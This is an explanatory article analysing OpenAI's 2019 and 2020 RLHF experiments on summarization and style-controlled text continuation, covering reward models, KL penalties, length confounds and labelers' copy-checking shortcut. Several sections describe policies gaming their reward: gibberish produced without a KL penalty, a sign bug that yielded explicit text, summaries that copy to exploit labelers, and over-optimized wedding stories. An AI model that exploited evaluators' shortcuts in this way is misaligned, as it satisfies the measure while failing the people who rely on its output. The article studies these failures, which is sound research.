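# Length confounds and evaluator shortcuts in early RLHF: the OpenAI summarization and text-continuation experiments of 2019 and 2020

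## How the 2019 and 2020 experiments turned human comparisons into training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pieces of text. Researchers show a hired judge, or labeler, several outputs for the same input and ask which is best. They use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give any output a single score. They then train the language model, called the policy in this role, to write outputs that score well. The method suits tasks such as summarizing, where people can recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for one.

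Two OpenAI papers applied this method to large pretrained language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, September 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were to continue a book excerpt in a given style, either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and to summarize news articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, September 2020) dropped the style tasks and trained larger models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, on Reddit posts alone, then tried them on news articles without further training. Labelers liked the results of both projects, but it was less clear exactly what they liked, since the 2019 summarizers mostly copied sentences from the source and the 2020 ones had learned to write longer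 summaries.

### The summarization data and a baseline that is hard to beat

The Reddit posts come from the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, which pairs about 3 million posts with short summaries written by their authors. The news articles come from the CNN/Daily Mail (CNN/DM) dataset, which uses the sites' own bullet-point highlights as summaries. *Point-less* (2019), a paper on news summarization, reports that the CNN/DM training set has about 287,000 pairs, with articles averaging 781 tokens (words or fragments of words) and summaries averaging 56.

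A reference summary is the human-written summary that comes with the dataset. An extractive summary consists of passages copied from the source, while an abstractive one puts the content into new words. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced the standard automatic measure, ROUGE, which counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that a machine's summary shares with human-written ones. Lead-3 is the baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source.

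Lead-3 does very well on news despite being crude, because journalists put the most important facts first, a structure that *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019) describes as an inverted pyramid. See, Liu and Manning, in *Get To The Point* (2017), also point to ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with the reference. An average article has 39 sentences, so there are many equally valid ways to pick three or four highlights, and rewording them makes a match with the one reference summary even less likely. The structure of news also affects the systems trained on it. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, in *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), compared the output of existing summarizers with the reference summaries and with lead-3, and every model they examined overlapped substantially more with lead-3.

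In the 2019 experiments, lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, scored 40.4 on CNN/DM by ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with the reference summaries. The supervised baseline, trained only to imitate those summaries, scored 39.5. Stiennon and colleagues chose TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, over CNN/DM mainly because they found that simple extractive baselines do poorly on it with human judges.

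The two projects also set different limits on summary length. In 2019 the policy could write up to 75 tokens, and labelers saw only summaries with a line break between tokens 55 and 75, where the researchers cut them off. During training, a summary without such a break got a fixed score of −1. In 2020 the researchers kept only posts whose reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts, and set the task as writing the best summary of fewer than 48 tokens. They chose the narrow range to limit the effect of length on quality, though a summary at the top of the range is still twice as long as one at the bottom.

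### From a choice to a score

In the 2019 experiments, the starting language model wrote four outputs for each input, and a labeler picked the best. Using four outputs rather than two was more efficient because the labeler could compare more of them after reading the article once. The researchers had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful.

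The reward model began as a copy of the starting language model with a new, randomly initialised final layer that puts out one number. Write $x$ for the input, $y_0,\dots,y_3$ for the four outputs, $b$ for the index of the labeler's choice and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The training loss is

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right].$$

The fraction, a softmax, turns four scores into four probabilities. If all four scores are equal, each output has a 25 percent chance of being the labeler's pick. Raising one output's score by 1 increases its chance to about 48 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

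In 2020 the labelers compared two summaries at a time. With $y_i$ as the winner and $y_{1-i}$ as the loser, the loss becomes

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_{1-i})\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the 2019 loss with two options in place of four, since $e^a/(e^a+e^b)$ equals $\sigma(a-b)$. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler prefers the first summary. A difference of 0 means an even chance and a difference of 1 means about 73 percent. (The 2019 paper and the conference version of the 2020 paper both print these losses without the minus sign. Minimising them as printed would train the network to predict the wrong answer. The 2022 revision of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* has the sign.)

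Both formulas depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score for a given article changes nothing, and the researchers could choose any zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the reference summaries. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the rewards, giving them mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's outputs, which matters for the arithmetic below. Both losses use only the labeler's choice of output, so they treat a choice based on accuracy the same as one based on something easier to see.

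### From a score to a policy

The next step trains the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that moves a model in small steps towards outputs that received more reward than expected. In each episode, the policy writes one output and the reward model scores it. The 2019 runs used 2 million episodes and at most 60,000 human labels, so the reward model scored more than thirty outputs for each human label. The 2020 runs used 1 million episodes, according to OpenAI's post *learning to summarize with human feedback*.

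PPO does not maximise the raw score. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\rho$ for the model it started from, the reward for an output is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}.$$

The second term is the KL penalty. Its logarithm is positive when the policy is more likely than the starting model to write $y$. The average of this logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 for TL;DR and 0.1 for CNN/DM, and Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05.

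The penalty preserves some variety in the policy's output and keeps that output close to the kind of text that the reward model can score meaningfully. In the style tasks, the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only style.

The main 2019 summarizers started from a pretrained model that had not been trained on the reference summaries, whereas in 2020 the starting model $\rho$ was the supervised baseline. The penalty therefore pulled the main 2019 policies back towards what GPT-2 would write after the prompt "TL;DR:", and the 2020 policies back towards the way Reddit users summarize.

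### Collecting labels while the policy changes

A reward model that has seen only the starting model's outputs will soon have to score texts unlike any in its training data, because the policy keeps moving. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by *online* collection: they gathered new labels on the current policy's outputs throughout the run and retrained the reward model 19 times after its first training. They fixed in advance how many labels they wanted before episode $n$. With $N_0$ labels at the start, $N$ at the end and $N_\pi$ episodes in all, the schedule was

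$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - (1 - n/N_\pi)^2\right),$$

which brings in three quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point. If the labelers fell behind, training paused.

The alternative in 2019 was *offline* collection, in which labelers judged only the starting model's outputs. For the style tasks it worked as well as online collection. For summarization it did worse. Labelers preferred the online TL;DR model to the offline one on 64 percent of posts in the paper's results table (the introduction gives 71 percent). However, the researchers could not afford to repeat runs, and they said a similar gap in the ROUGE scores might be largely noise.

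Online collection was also awkward to run. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, reports a delay of about 30 minutes between generating a sample and getting its label back, which left little time to check the labelers' work. The researchers concluded that they should collect labels in batches: label a large set of outputs, train the reward model on it, train the policy with the reward model frozen, then sample from the new policy and repeat. Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020, in what they confusingly call the offline setting. Their batches mixed summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the reference set and various baselines. They changed the procedure as the labels accumulated, and the dataset they released holds 64,832 comparisons.

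### Why a slight preference can become a strong habit

Suppose the policy could optimise $R$ perfectly. At the optimum the value of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ must be the same for every output the model can write, since otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from an output with a lower value to one with a higher value. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

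The ideal policy is therefore the starting model with each output's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose two summaries' rewards differ by 0.1, which after rescaling is a tenth of a standard deviation and hardly a preference. At the 2019 TL;DR setting of $\beta = 0.03$, the odds of the higher-scoring summary against the other rise by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.03}$, or about 28. At the CNN/DM setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the same gap multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

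Suppose outputs with some feature get a bonus of 0.1 but otherwise score the same as outputs without it. If 10 percent of the starting model's outputs have the feature, about 76 percent of the ideal policy's outputs will have it at $\beta = 0.03$, and about 23 percent at $\beta = 0.1$.

The 2020 reward scores kept their meaning as log odds, so one can work directly from the labelers' votes. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model equally likely to write either of two outputs, the ideal policy reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly. If labelers split 55 to 45, so does the policy. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds are raised to the twentieth power, and the same split becomes roughly 55 to 1.

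The size of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it, so the 0.03 used in 2019 and the 0.05 used in 2020 are not directly comparable.

The assumption that outputs "otherwise score alike" also leaves out a case: a feature can spread even when outputs that have it don't score higher on average. It spreads if the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among outputs that have it than among those that lack it. When $\beta$ is small, a few top-scoring outputs dominate these averages, so the feature can spread if those outputs tend to have it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar condition for models that flatter their users, but its $\beta$ multiplies the reward, so a large $\beta$ there corresponds to a small one here.

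Real training fell short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could measure the shortfall only in a small test, with a 124-million-parameter model and a sentiment classifier in place of the labelers. There they knew the true reward and could estimate the best attainable result by sampling. After 2 million episodes, the number in their main experiments, the policy's reward was still well below the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The factor of 28 is therefore a better guide to what training was pushing toward than to how any particular summarizer turned out. The formula also can only reweight what the starting model already writes, so a feature with zero probability at the start stays at zero.

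The same exponential applies to errors in the reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works through the case where something irrelevant biases the labelers' choices and the reward model learns that bias as a shift in reward. The shift multiplies the relative odds of two responses just as a real difference in quality would.

A confound is a second difference between the things being compared that could explain the result just as well as the difference being studied. Length was a confound in the 2020 experiment because a longer summary can hold more of the post, so a labeler who picks it may be rewarding better content, length itself, or both. An evaluator shortcut is an easily checked feature that a judge uses in place of the quality the task calls for. OpenAI's researchers suspected that their 2019 labelers took a shortcut by checking whether sentences were copied from the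 article, which is much faster than judging whether they were the right sentences to pick.

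## Text continuation: rewarding style at a fixed length

The two style tasks were the easier half of the 2019 project. Ziegler and colleagues took excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a dataset of fiction, and had the policy write the next 24 tokens. A labeler read each excerpt with four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one in the first task and the most "vividly descriptive" one in the second. The starting model was GPT-2 after further ordinary training on BookCorpus, so it could write passable fiction before the labelers' judgments were used to train it.

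The researchers kept the continuations to nearly the same length. When preparing continuations for labelers, they sampled until one had a period between tokens 16 and 24, then cut it off at that period. During reinforcement learning, a continuation without such a period got a fixed reward of −1, which on the rescaled rewards was one standard deviation below the starting model's average.

The researchers described the cut as a crude approximation to the end of a sentence, meant to make the labelers' task easier. It also kept a policy from winning by writing longer passages, which mattered most for descriptiveness. Labelers had been asked to judge "both on the quantity and on the vividness of physical details" and to ignore abstract facts. A longer passage has a legitimate advantage under that instruction because it has room for more details, so a policy that could choose its own length could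 have raised its score simply by writing more. With the cut, the longest continuation could be at most 1.5 times the length of the shortest, and the same limits applied to the starting model when labelers compared it with the policy.

The published samples give no sign that the trained model won by writing longer continuations. For the first two excerpts in the descriptiveness samples, each model's continuations average about 15 words. This covers only six continuations from each model, but they clearly differ in content rather than length.

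### Strong results from 5,000 labels

To compare two models, the researchers drew 1,024 excerpts from the BookCorpus test set and sampled two continuations from each model. Three labelers then picked the best of the four, and the majority decided which model won. The table shows how often labelers preferred a model trained on 5,000 offline labels.

| Compared with | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
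| the starting model | 88% | 86% |
| a model trained on a review-sentiment classifier | 77% | not applicable |
| a model trained on 20,000 offline labels | 48% | 47% |
| a model trained on 5,000 online labels | 50% | 48% |

Quadrupling the number of labels brought no clear gain. With 1,024 excerpts, the standard error on a share near 50 percent is about 1.6 points, so a result of 48 percent is weak evidence of a real difference, and 47 percent is only slightly stronger. Variation between training runs is a bigger unknown. Ziegler and colleagues had no estimate of it, so they omitted error bars, and they attributed the poor results of a descriptiveness model trained on 2,500 labels to randomness in the reinforcement learning. An open-source reproduction, *lm human preference details*, plots learning curves for both tasks over ten random seeds, though it uses the 124-million-parameter GPT-2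 instead of the 774-million-parameter one.

OpenAI noted in its post that the labelers who gave these verdicts were also the ones whose choices had trained the models. The 88 and 86 percent figures therefore show that the policy had learned what these labelers picked as happy or vivid prose, which other readers might judge differently.

Picking one option out of four conveys at most two bits, so the 5,000 choices contain at most 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte. Much of that was noise, since two labelers agreed on the happiest of four continuations only 38 percent of the time. That is too little data to teach a network from scratch what happiness looks like in prose, but the reward model began as a copy of a language model that had already been trained on a great deal of text. Ziegler and colleagues point to OpenAI work from 2017 in which a model trained only to generate text could learn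 to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. On that view, the network could already distinguish happy text from sad text, and the labels mainly had to indicate which of its existing distinctions to reward. The same would hold for any other feature that a pretrained network already represents, including ones the researchers would rather not reward.

Whether 5,000 labels are enough also depends on the measure of success. In the mock-sentiment test, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human labelers. The reward was the log odds that a text is a positive review, and the simulated labeler always picked the continuation with the higher score, so its choices had no noise. Even so, the 124-million-parameter policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices to do nearly as well as a policy trained directly on the classifier's score. The researchers could measure even small shortfalls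 in that score, whereas human labelers comparing two short, happy passages probably stop noticing differences much sooner. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on learning from preferences without a separate reward model, used the same kind of test on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier scoring four continuations for each of 25,000 openings.

The researchers also trained a policy on the classifier's score, as a cheap alternative to human labels. The policy trained on 5,000 human choices beat it 77 percent of the time. Both policies were meant to make the text more positive, but a positive product review is a poor model for a happy moment in a story. Given a scene in a hall with two hearths, the classifier-trained policy wrote "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." Given three people arriving at a police station, it had a boy say that some men had kidnapped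 a friend.

### Smiles, hands and eyes

The paper prints nine sentiment continuations from each model, three for each of three randomly drawn excerpts. A smile appears in seven of the human-trained policy's continuations, two of the classifier-trained policy's, and none of the starting model's. In the excerpt set at a police station, the constable smiles in all three of the human-trained policy's versions. In the excerpt set in a hall, the starting model produced threats and a refusal to fight, while the human-trained policy has one character smile at another "and waited for her to smile back", then adds that she was already smiling.

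The descriptiveness samples show a similar pattern. All nine of the trained policy's continuations mention a part of the body, compared with one of the starting model's nine. Characters shake their heads, press their lips together, wrinkle their noses and dig their fingers into someone's flesh. The researchers had asked for details that convey what a scene looks, sounds or smells like. The trained policy's continuations include some moonlight and a sword, but no smells and very little about the setting.

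The samples are small, and the counts do not show that labelers reacted to the word "smile" itself, but they are consistent with the limits on the task. Two dozen tokens leave hardly any room for good news to arrive and someone to react to it, while a smile takes one word and fits almost any scene with people in it. Gestures and physical details are similarly brief. The researchers had also told labelers to consider the characters' moods, and a smile is good evidence of mood, so a labeler who picked the smiling continuation was usually following the instructions.

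The policy faced almost no penalty for repeating a device across continuations. A labeler compared four continuations of one excerpt and had no reason to penalise a device because it had also appeared in continuations of the previous fifty excerpts. The reward model also scored each text separately. The smiling constable may be a good choice each time, even if someone reading a hundred of these continuations in a row would find them monotonous.

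### What the researchers left to the KL penalty

Labelers judged only style, so the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. The penalty therefore helped define the task, which was to write continuations that labelers found happy or vivid and that GPT-2 might plausibly have written.

For the summarization tasks the researchers fixed the penalty's weight $\beta$ in advance. For the style tasks they fixed the amount of drift instead, because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. They set a target of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness (a nat is the unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence when one uses natural logarithms) and adjusted $\beta$ as training went on:

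$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

If the policy had drifted to 11 nats against a target of 10, $e_t$ was 0.1 and $\beta$ rose by 1 percent. Clipping limited each change to at most 2 percent. A divergence of 10 nats over 24 tokens means that the policy gave each token of its own output, on average, about 1.5 times the probability the starting model would have. For descriptiveness the factor was about 1.3. These modest changes per token were enough to win more than 85 percent of comparisons.

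The researchers also ran the mock-sentiment task with no penalty. The policy then wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" after each of the three excerpts they published, including one where a character wonders whether someone was really on an aircraft that exploded. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varied output, made the text more varied, but it was still gibberish, and phrases like "Love this ride" appeared after every excerpt. Both policies averaged about +8 on the classifier's scale, which corresponds to 99.97 percent confidence that the text is a positive review.

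The training worked extremely well by the classifier's measure, but the classifier had learned to separate good reviews from bad ones, and its scores meant little for strings that no reviewer would write. A reward model trained on human choices has the same weakness, especially with offline labels, because labelers who see only the starting model's reasonably fluent prose have few chances to reject gibberish.

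### A reversed sign

One training run went wrong in a way that shows how the reward and the penalty work separately. While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The net effect, as Ziegler and colleagues describe it, was a policy that sought negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. In the notation of the training objective, it was in effect maximising

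$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}.$$

The labelers' instructions determined which text rated lowest, and therefore what the policy learned to write. The researchers had told labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if the attitude was positive. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The result was fluent and, in the paper's words, "maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when the run had finished. They suggested giving labelers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production.

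An instruction that the researchers had included to exclude rare cases thus ended up determining the whole output. This is the exponential reweighting from the previous section with the sign of the reward reversed. The ideal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{-r/\beta}$, so initially rare texts can dominate if their scores are low enough.

### The wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post from November 2022, repeats a story it attributes to Paul Christiano, one of the researchers on the 2019 project. While he was at OpenAI, he and his colleagues reportedly trained a GPT policy against a positive-sentiment reward model for too long and accidentally over-optimized it. Whatever the prompt, the text ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the policy ended its story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated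 story about a wedding.

The post's author introduces this as an anecdote that went "something like this" and gives no samples. According to the post, Christiano said that they had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, and that as far as he knew OpenAI had not investigated further. It is also unclear whether this was one of the 2019 runs, because those policies wrote only 24 tokens at a time, which leaves little room to end one story and begin another. If the story is accurate, the reward model probably gave higher scores to weddings than to other happy events, so the policy learned to write about weddings after any opening, much as the published samples favour smiles.

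The post also argued, more broadly, that RLHF makes language models settle on a few stereotyped outputs. That argument needs separate caution. The author later added a correction saying that the main model examined, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, had apparently not been trained with RLHF. A March 2023 follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that the results did not reproduce in text-davinci-003, which had been. Neither the correction nor the follow-up is evidence for or against the wedding story.

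### When the surface is the target

Continuations full of smiling characters are monotonous, but they are close to what the researchers had asked for. A labeler can check two dozen words for happiness or physical detail just by reading them, so a quick judgement is largely the same as the intended one. To judge a summary, the labeler has to go back to the source and check whether the claims are true and the important points are included. The 2019 summarizers learned from up to 60,000 labels, twelve times as many as the style models needed, and their outputs also had narrow length limits, but labelers could still rely on a surface feature, such as copied sentences, instead of judging the quality that the researchers cared about.

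## Why the 2019 summarizers learned to copy

For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues trained policies on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 online labels. As in the style tasks, they compared two systems at a time on 1,024 test inputs and decided each comparison by the majority vote of three labelers. In this task, the labelers saw one summary from each system. The table shows how often the first-named system won, where "policy" means the one trained on 60,000 labels.

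| Comparison | TL;DR | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| policy vs. starting model | 96% | 91% |
| policy vs. supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| policy vs. reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| policy vs. lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| lead-3 vs. supervised baseline | 97% | 89% |
| lead-3 vs. reference summaries | 97% | 89% |

By these votes, the policy's summaries were far better than the human reference summaries in the datasets, and somewhat worse than those of a program that copies the first three sentences. The researchers called the wins over the references "worrisome". The ranking by ROUGE was also different. On CNN/DM the policy scored 37.4 on ROUGE-1, about two points below the supervised baseline, and it trailed that baseline on TL;DR too.

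More labels did not clearly help either. On TL;DR, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the 15,000-label policy 79 percent of the time but the 30,000-label policy only 40 percent of the time. On CNN/DM, it beat the 30,000-label policy and narrowly lost to the 15,000-label one. The researchers suspected that noise had affected these comparisons.

### Copied sentences and skipped openings

The policy had become almost entirely extractive, copying whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on TL;DR and 98 percent on CNN/DM. Some earlier summarizers had a built-in mechanism for copying words, but GPT-2 had none, so the copying came from training. Training did not use the reference summaries, so the policy did not learn to copy from them. OpenAI also reported, in its post on the project, that about 97 percent of the sentences in the CNN/DM references and 99 percent of those in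 the TL;DR references do not appear in the source.

The researchers called their models "smart copiers" because the models varied what they copied. On CNN/DM, 77.6 percent of the policy's summaries began with the article's first three words. Among the 297 articles that opened with a label and a colon, such as "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown", the share was 1.4 percent. On TL;DR, the share was 28.3 percent overall and 0.2 percent for posts that opened with a word like "hi" or "okay".

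However, this skill may not have come from the labelers. The starting model also avoided such openings, copying the article's first three words in 10.4 percent of all CNN/DM summaries but only 1.0 percent of those for articles with a colon. Ziegler and colleagues therefore said they could not establish that the reward model had learned anything smarter than rewarding copying.

The paper's three Reddit examples show this behavior. One post, about a musician, opens with "Okay, this was actually going to go into a comment on youtube". The policy skipped that paragraph and copied the start of the next one almost word for word.

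In another post, the writer enjoyed the early seasons of a television series but thought the seventh was terrible. The policy copied four sentences about the early seasons and left out the complaint. Each sentence is faithful to the post, but someone who read only the summary would think the writer had liked the whole series.

In the remaining example, about a disputed vote count, the writer gives a hypothetical case, starting with "E.g.", in which a machine shows 120 votes and officials report 100. The policy copied the numbers without the "E.g.", so the hypothetical reads as a report of what happened. A copied sentence is usually still true, but not if it depends on text the policy didn't copy.

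### How occasional copying took over

The starting model copied about 4 percent of its sentences on TL;DR and 8 percent on CNN/DM. When it wrote its own sentences, it often made things up, and the researchers found only 6 of 30 summaries accurate on each dataset. A labeler choosing among four such summaries had a good reason to pick one that copied.

The reward model learned from those choices to score copied text higher, and PPO then made the policy copy more. Because the researchers collected data online, labelers next judged this policy's outputs, and the researchers retrained the reward model on the results. Throughout the run, they also collected comparisons of two summaries from the current policy with two from the starting model, and trained the reward model on these too. Labelers therefore probably kept seeing copies next to inaccurate paraphrases even after the policy had almost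 stopped paraphrasing.

The reward for copying need not have been large. If we simplify by treating the sentence shares above as shares of whole summaries, going from 8 to 98 percent on CNN/DM multiplies the odds of copying by roughly 400. Under the exponential formula for an ideal policy, with $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of about 0.6 standard deviations is enough to produce that increase. On TL;DR, where $\beta$ was 0.03, an advantage of about 0.12 standard deviations would take copying from 4 to 71 percent. Real training fell short of the ideal, so the actual advantages were probably larger.

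The formula does not explain the results of running the same kind of training from the supervised baseline. On CNN/DM, that model already copied 16 percent of its sentences, twice the share of the original starting model, yet after training it copied only 30 percent. On TL;DR, it copied 6 percent after training. With an equal reward for copying, both figures should have been much higher. The researchers do not offer an explanation, but perhaps labelers saw mostly paraphrases from this policy and so taught its reward model less about copying. The model that combined supervised and reward training had the best average ROUGE score of any system they trained on either dataset, but labelers preferred the policy that copied more 80 percent of the time on TL;DR and 74 percent of the time on CNN/DM.

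### How far accuracy explains the votes

One of the two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offered for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. They read 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted those that made only claims the source supported. The policy was accurate in 26 of 30 cases on TL;DR and 29 of 30 on CNN/DM, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised baseline and 11 and 20 for the combined model. The last two models paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences in ways that made the summaries false.

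A simple calculation shows how much of the labelers' preference this could account for. Suppose they always chose an accurate summary over an inaccurate one and otherwise picked at random. If a share $a$ of the policy's summaries are accurate and a share $b$ of its opponent's are, the policy should win

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

of the comparisons. The researchers published no accuracy count for the references, so the last row assumes that all of them are accurate.

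| Policy compared with | TL;DR, predicted | TL;DR, actual | CNN/DM, predicted | CNN/DM, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 83% | 96% | 88% | 91% |
| supervised baseline | 80% | 97% | 67% | 80% |
| combined model | 75% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| reference summaries | 43% | 96% | 48% | 84% |

With only 30 summaries per model, the predictions in the first three rows have a standard error of about five points. Accuracy can justify a clear preference for the policy over the other models, but labelers preferred it to the supervised baseline more strongly than this rule predicts.

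Accuracy alone cannot explain why labelers preferred the policy's summaries to accurate references, because if they judged only by accuracy, the policy should narrowly lose those comparisons. A few inaccurate references would not account for the difference either. For accuracy alone to produce the actual results, about seven in ten CNN/DM references and practically every TL;DR reference would have to be inaccurate.

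### The case for a shortcut

The researchers' other explanation is that labelers took a shortcut by checking for copying instead of judging quality. OpenAI described the rule in its post as "if the summary copies, then select it." The researchers also reported disagreeing with the labelers about the reference summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

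The shortcut would have begun as a sensible way to check accuracy. A labeler can match a copied sentence to the source at a glance, but verifying a paraphrase requires finding the relevant passage, understanding it and comparing the meaning. Choosing the copy gives the right answer when the alternative is a false paraphrase, and the starting model produced many of those. But a labeler who has not checked the meaning cannot tell a good paraphrase from a bad one, and so rejects the good ones too.

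The labelers' votes fit this account. Lead-3 beat both the supervised baseline and the references 97 percent of the time on TL;DR and 89 percent of the time on CNN/DM. Yet the supervised baseline was accurate in only 8 of 30 cases on TL;DR. If labelers had been checking accuracy, and the references were as good as the researchers thought, the references should have done much better against lead-3 than the baseline did.

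That argument depends on the researchers' opinion of the references, and there are reasons to doubt that opinion. They did not report how many references they had checked. One of the three TL;DR references in the paper reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and few labelers would prefer that to another summary.

The CNN/DM references have problems too. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) had freelance writers summarize news articles, and raters judged those summaries much better than the original references. When the OpenAI team went back to CNN/DM for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they generally agreed with labelers who preferred lead-3 to the references.

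Lead-3 is also a reasonable summary of many news stories. *Facet-Aware Evaluation for Extractive Summarization* (2019) found that "scroll down for video" is the fourth sentence of many CNN/DM articles, and that the three sentences before it are often enough to summarize the article. A labeler who chose lead-3 over a poor set of highlights may therefore have chosen the better summary.

The shortcut also cannot explain all of the labelers' choices. On CNN/DM, nearly all of the policy's sentences and all of lead-3's were copies, so a labeler who checked only for copying should have rated the two about equally. Labelers chose lead-3 60 percent of the time, which suggests that they cared to some extent about which sentences a summary contained. The policy's narrower loss to lead-3 on TL;DR fits the shortcut better, because 29 percent of the policy's sentences there were not exact copies.

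The researchers inferred the shortcut from the votes and the labelers' incentive to work fast, without evidence such as how long labelers spent on each comparison or how they explained their choices. The shortcut plausibly explains much of the labelers' preference for copied summaries over the references, especially on TL;DR, but other features that copied summaries shared could have produced the same votes.

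### Length as another possible explanation

Some of the labelers' preference for the policy's summaries over the references may have been a preference for longer summaries. The policy's summaries, as labelers saw them, ended between tokens 55 and 75. The researchers trimmed lead-3 in a similar way, which sometimes left it with only two sentences, but they do not describe any length matching for the references. The effect of length on this preference is an inference from the set-up, since the researchers did not test it.

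In the three published examples from TL;DR, the policy's summaries average 57 words and the references 21. In the three from CNN/DM, they average 50 and 39. Labelers also preferred the policy to the references by a wider margin on TL;DR, where the difference in length is greater, but six examples and two datasets are far too few to establish a connection. Later research makes the possibility hard to dismiss. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* cites a 2022 finding by Liu and colleagues that length confounds human evaluations of summaries.

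Length may also have hurt the supervised baseline, which had learned to write like the references. One of its published summaries reads "10/10 would watch again". If the researchers required at least 55 tokens from this model before showing its summaries to labelers, it had to write longer summaries than it had learned to write. If they did not, labelers were comparing its summaries with longer ones. Either could help explain why it lost more often than its accuracy predicts.

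The comparison between the policy and lead-3 is less susceptible to this problem, because the researchers applied similar length limits to both. The policy also had its worst result in this comparison.

### Random mistakes or a different standard

Labelers might have disagreed with the researchers because they were careless or because they were consistently judging something else. Carelessness makes a reward model less precise, which more labels can partly offset. But if labelers share a different standard from the researchers, collecting more labels only trains the reward model to follow that standard more closely.

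Agreement rates can help distinguish these cases. During data collection, five labelers answered 5 percent of the queries independently. Ziegler and colleagues later took 100 of these queries for each of two tasks, and two authors answered each query. The table shows how often two people picked the same output out of four.

| Who was compared | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |
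| an author and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| random choices | 25% | 25% |

Suppose a labeler judges as an author would with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise picks at random. If the agreement rate between two authors exceeds chance by $A$, the rate between an author and a labeler should exceed it by $\lambda A$, and the rate between two labelers by $\lambda^2 A$. Two labelers should agree least often because both sometimes pick at random.

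The sentiment results follow this pattern. They imply that $\lambda$ is about 0.5, which predicts that two labelers will agree 35 percent of the time, close to the actual 38 percent. On TL;DR, $\lambda$ is about 0.36, which predicts 30 percent agreement, but labelers agreed with each other 46 percent of the time. The labelers seem to have shared some standard that the authors did not share.

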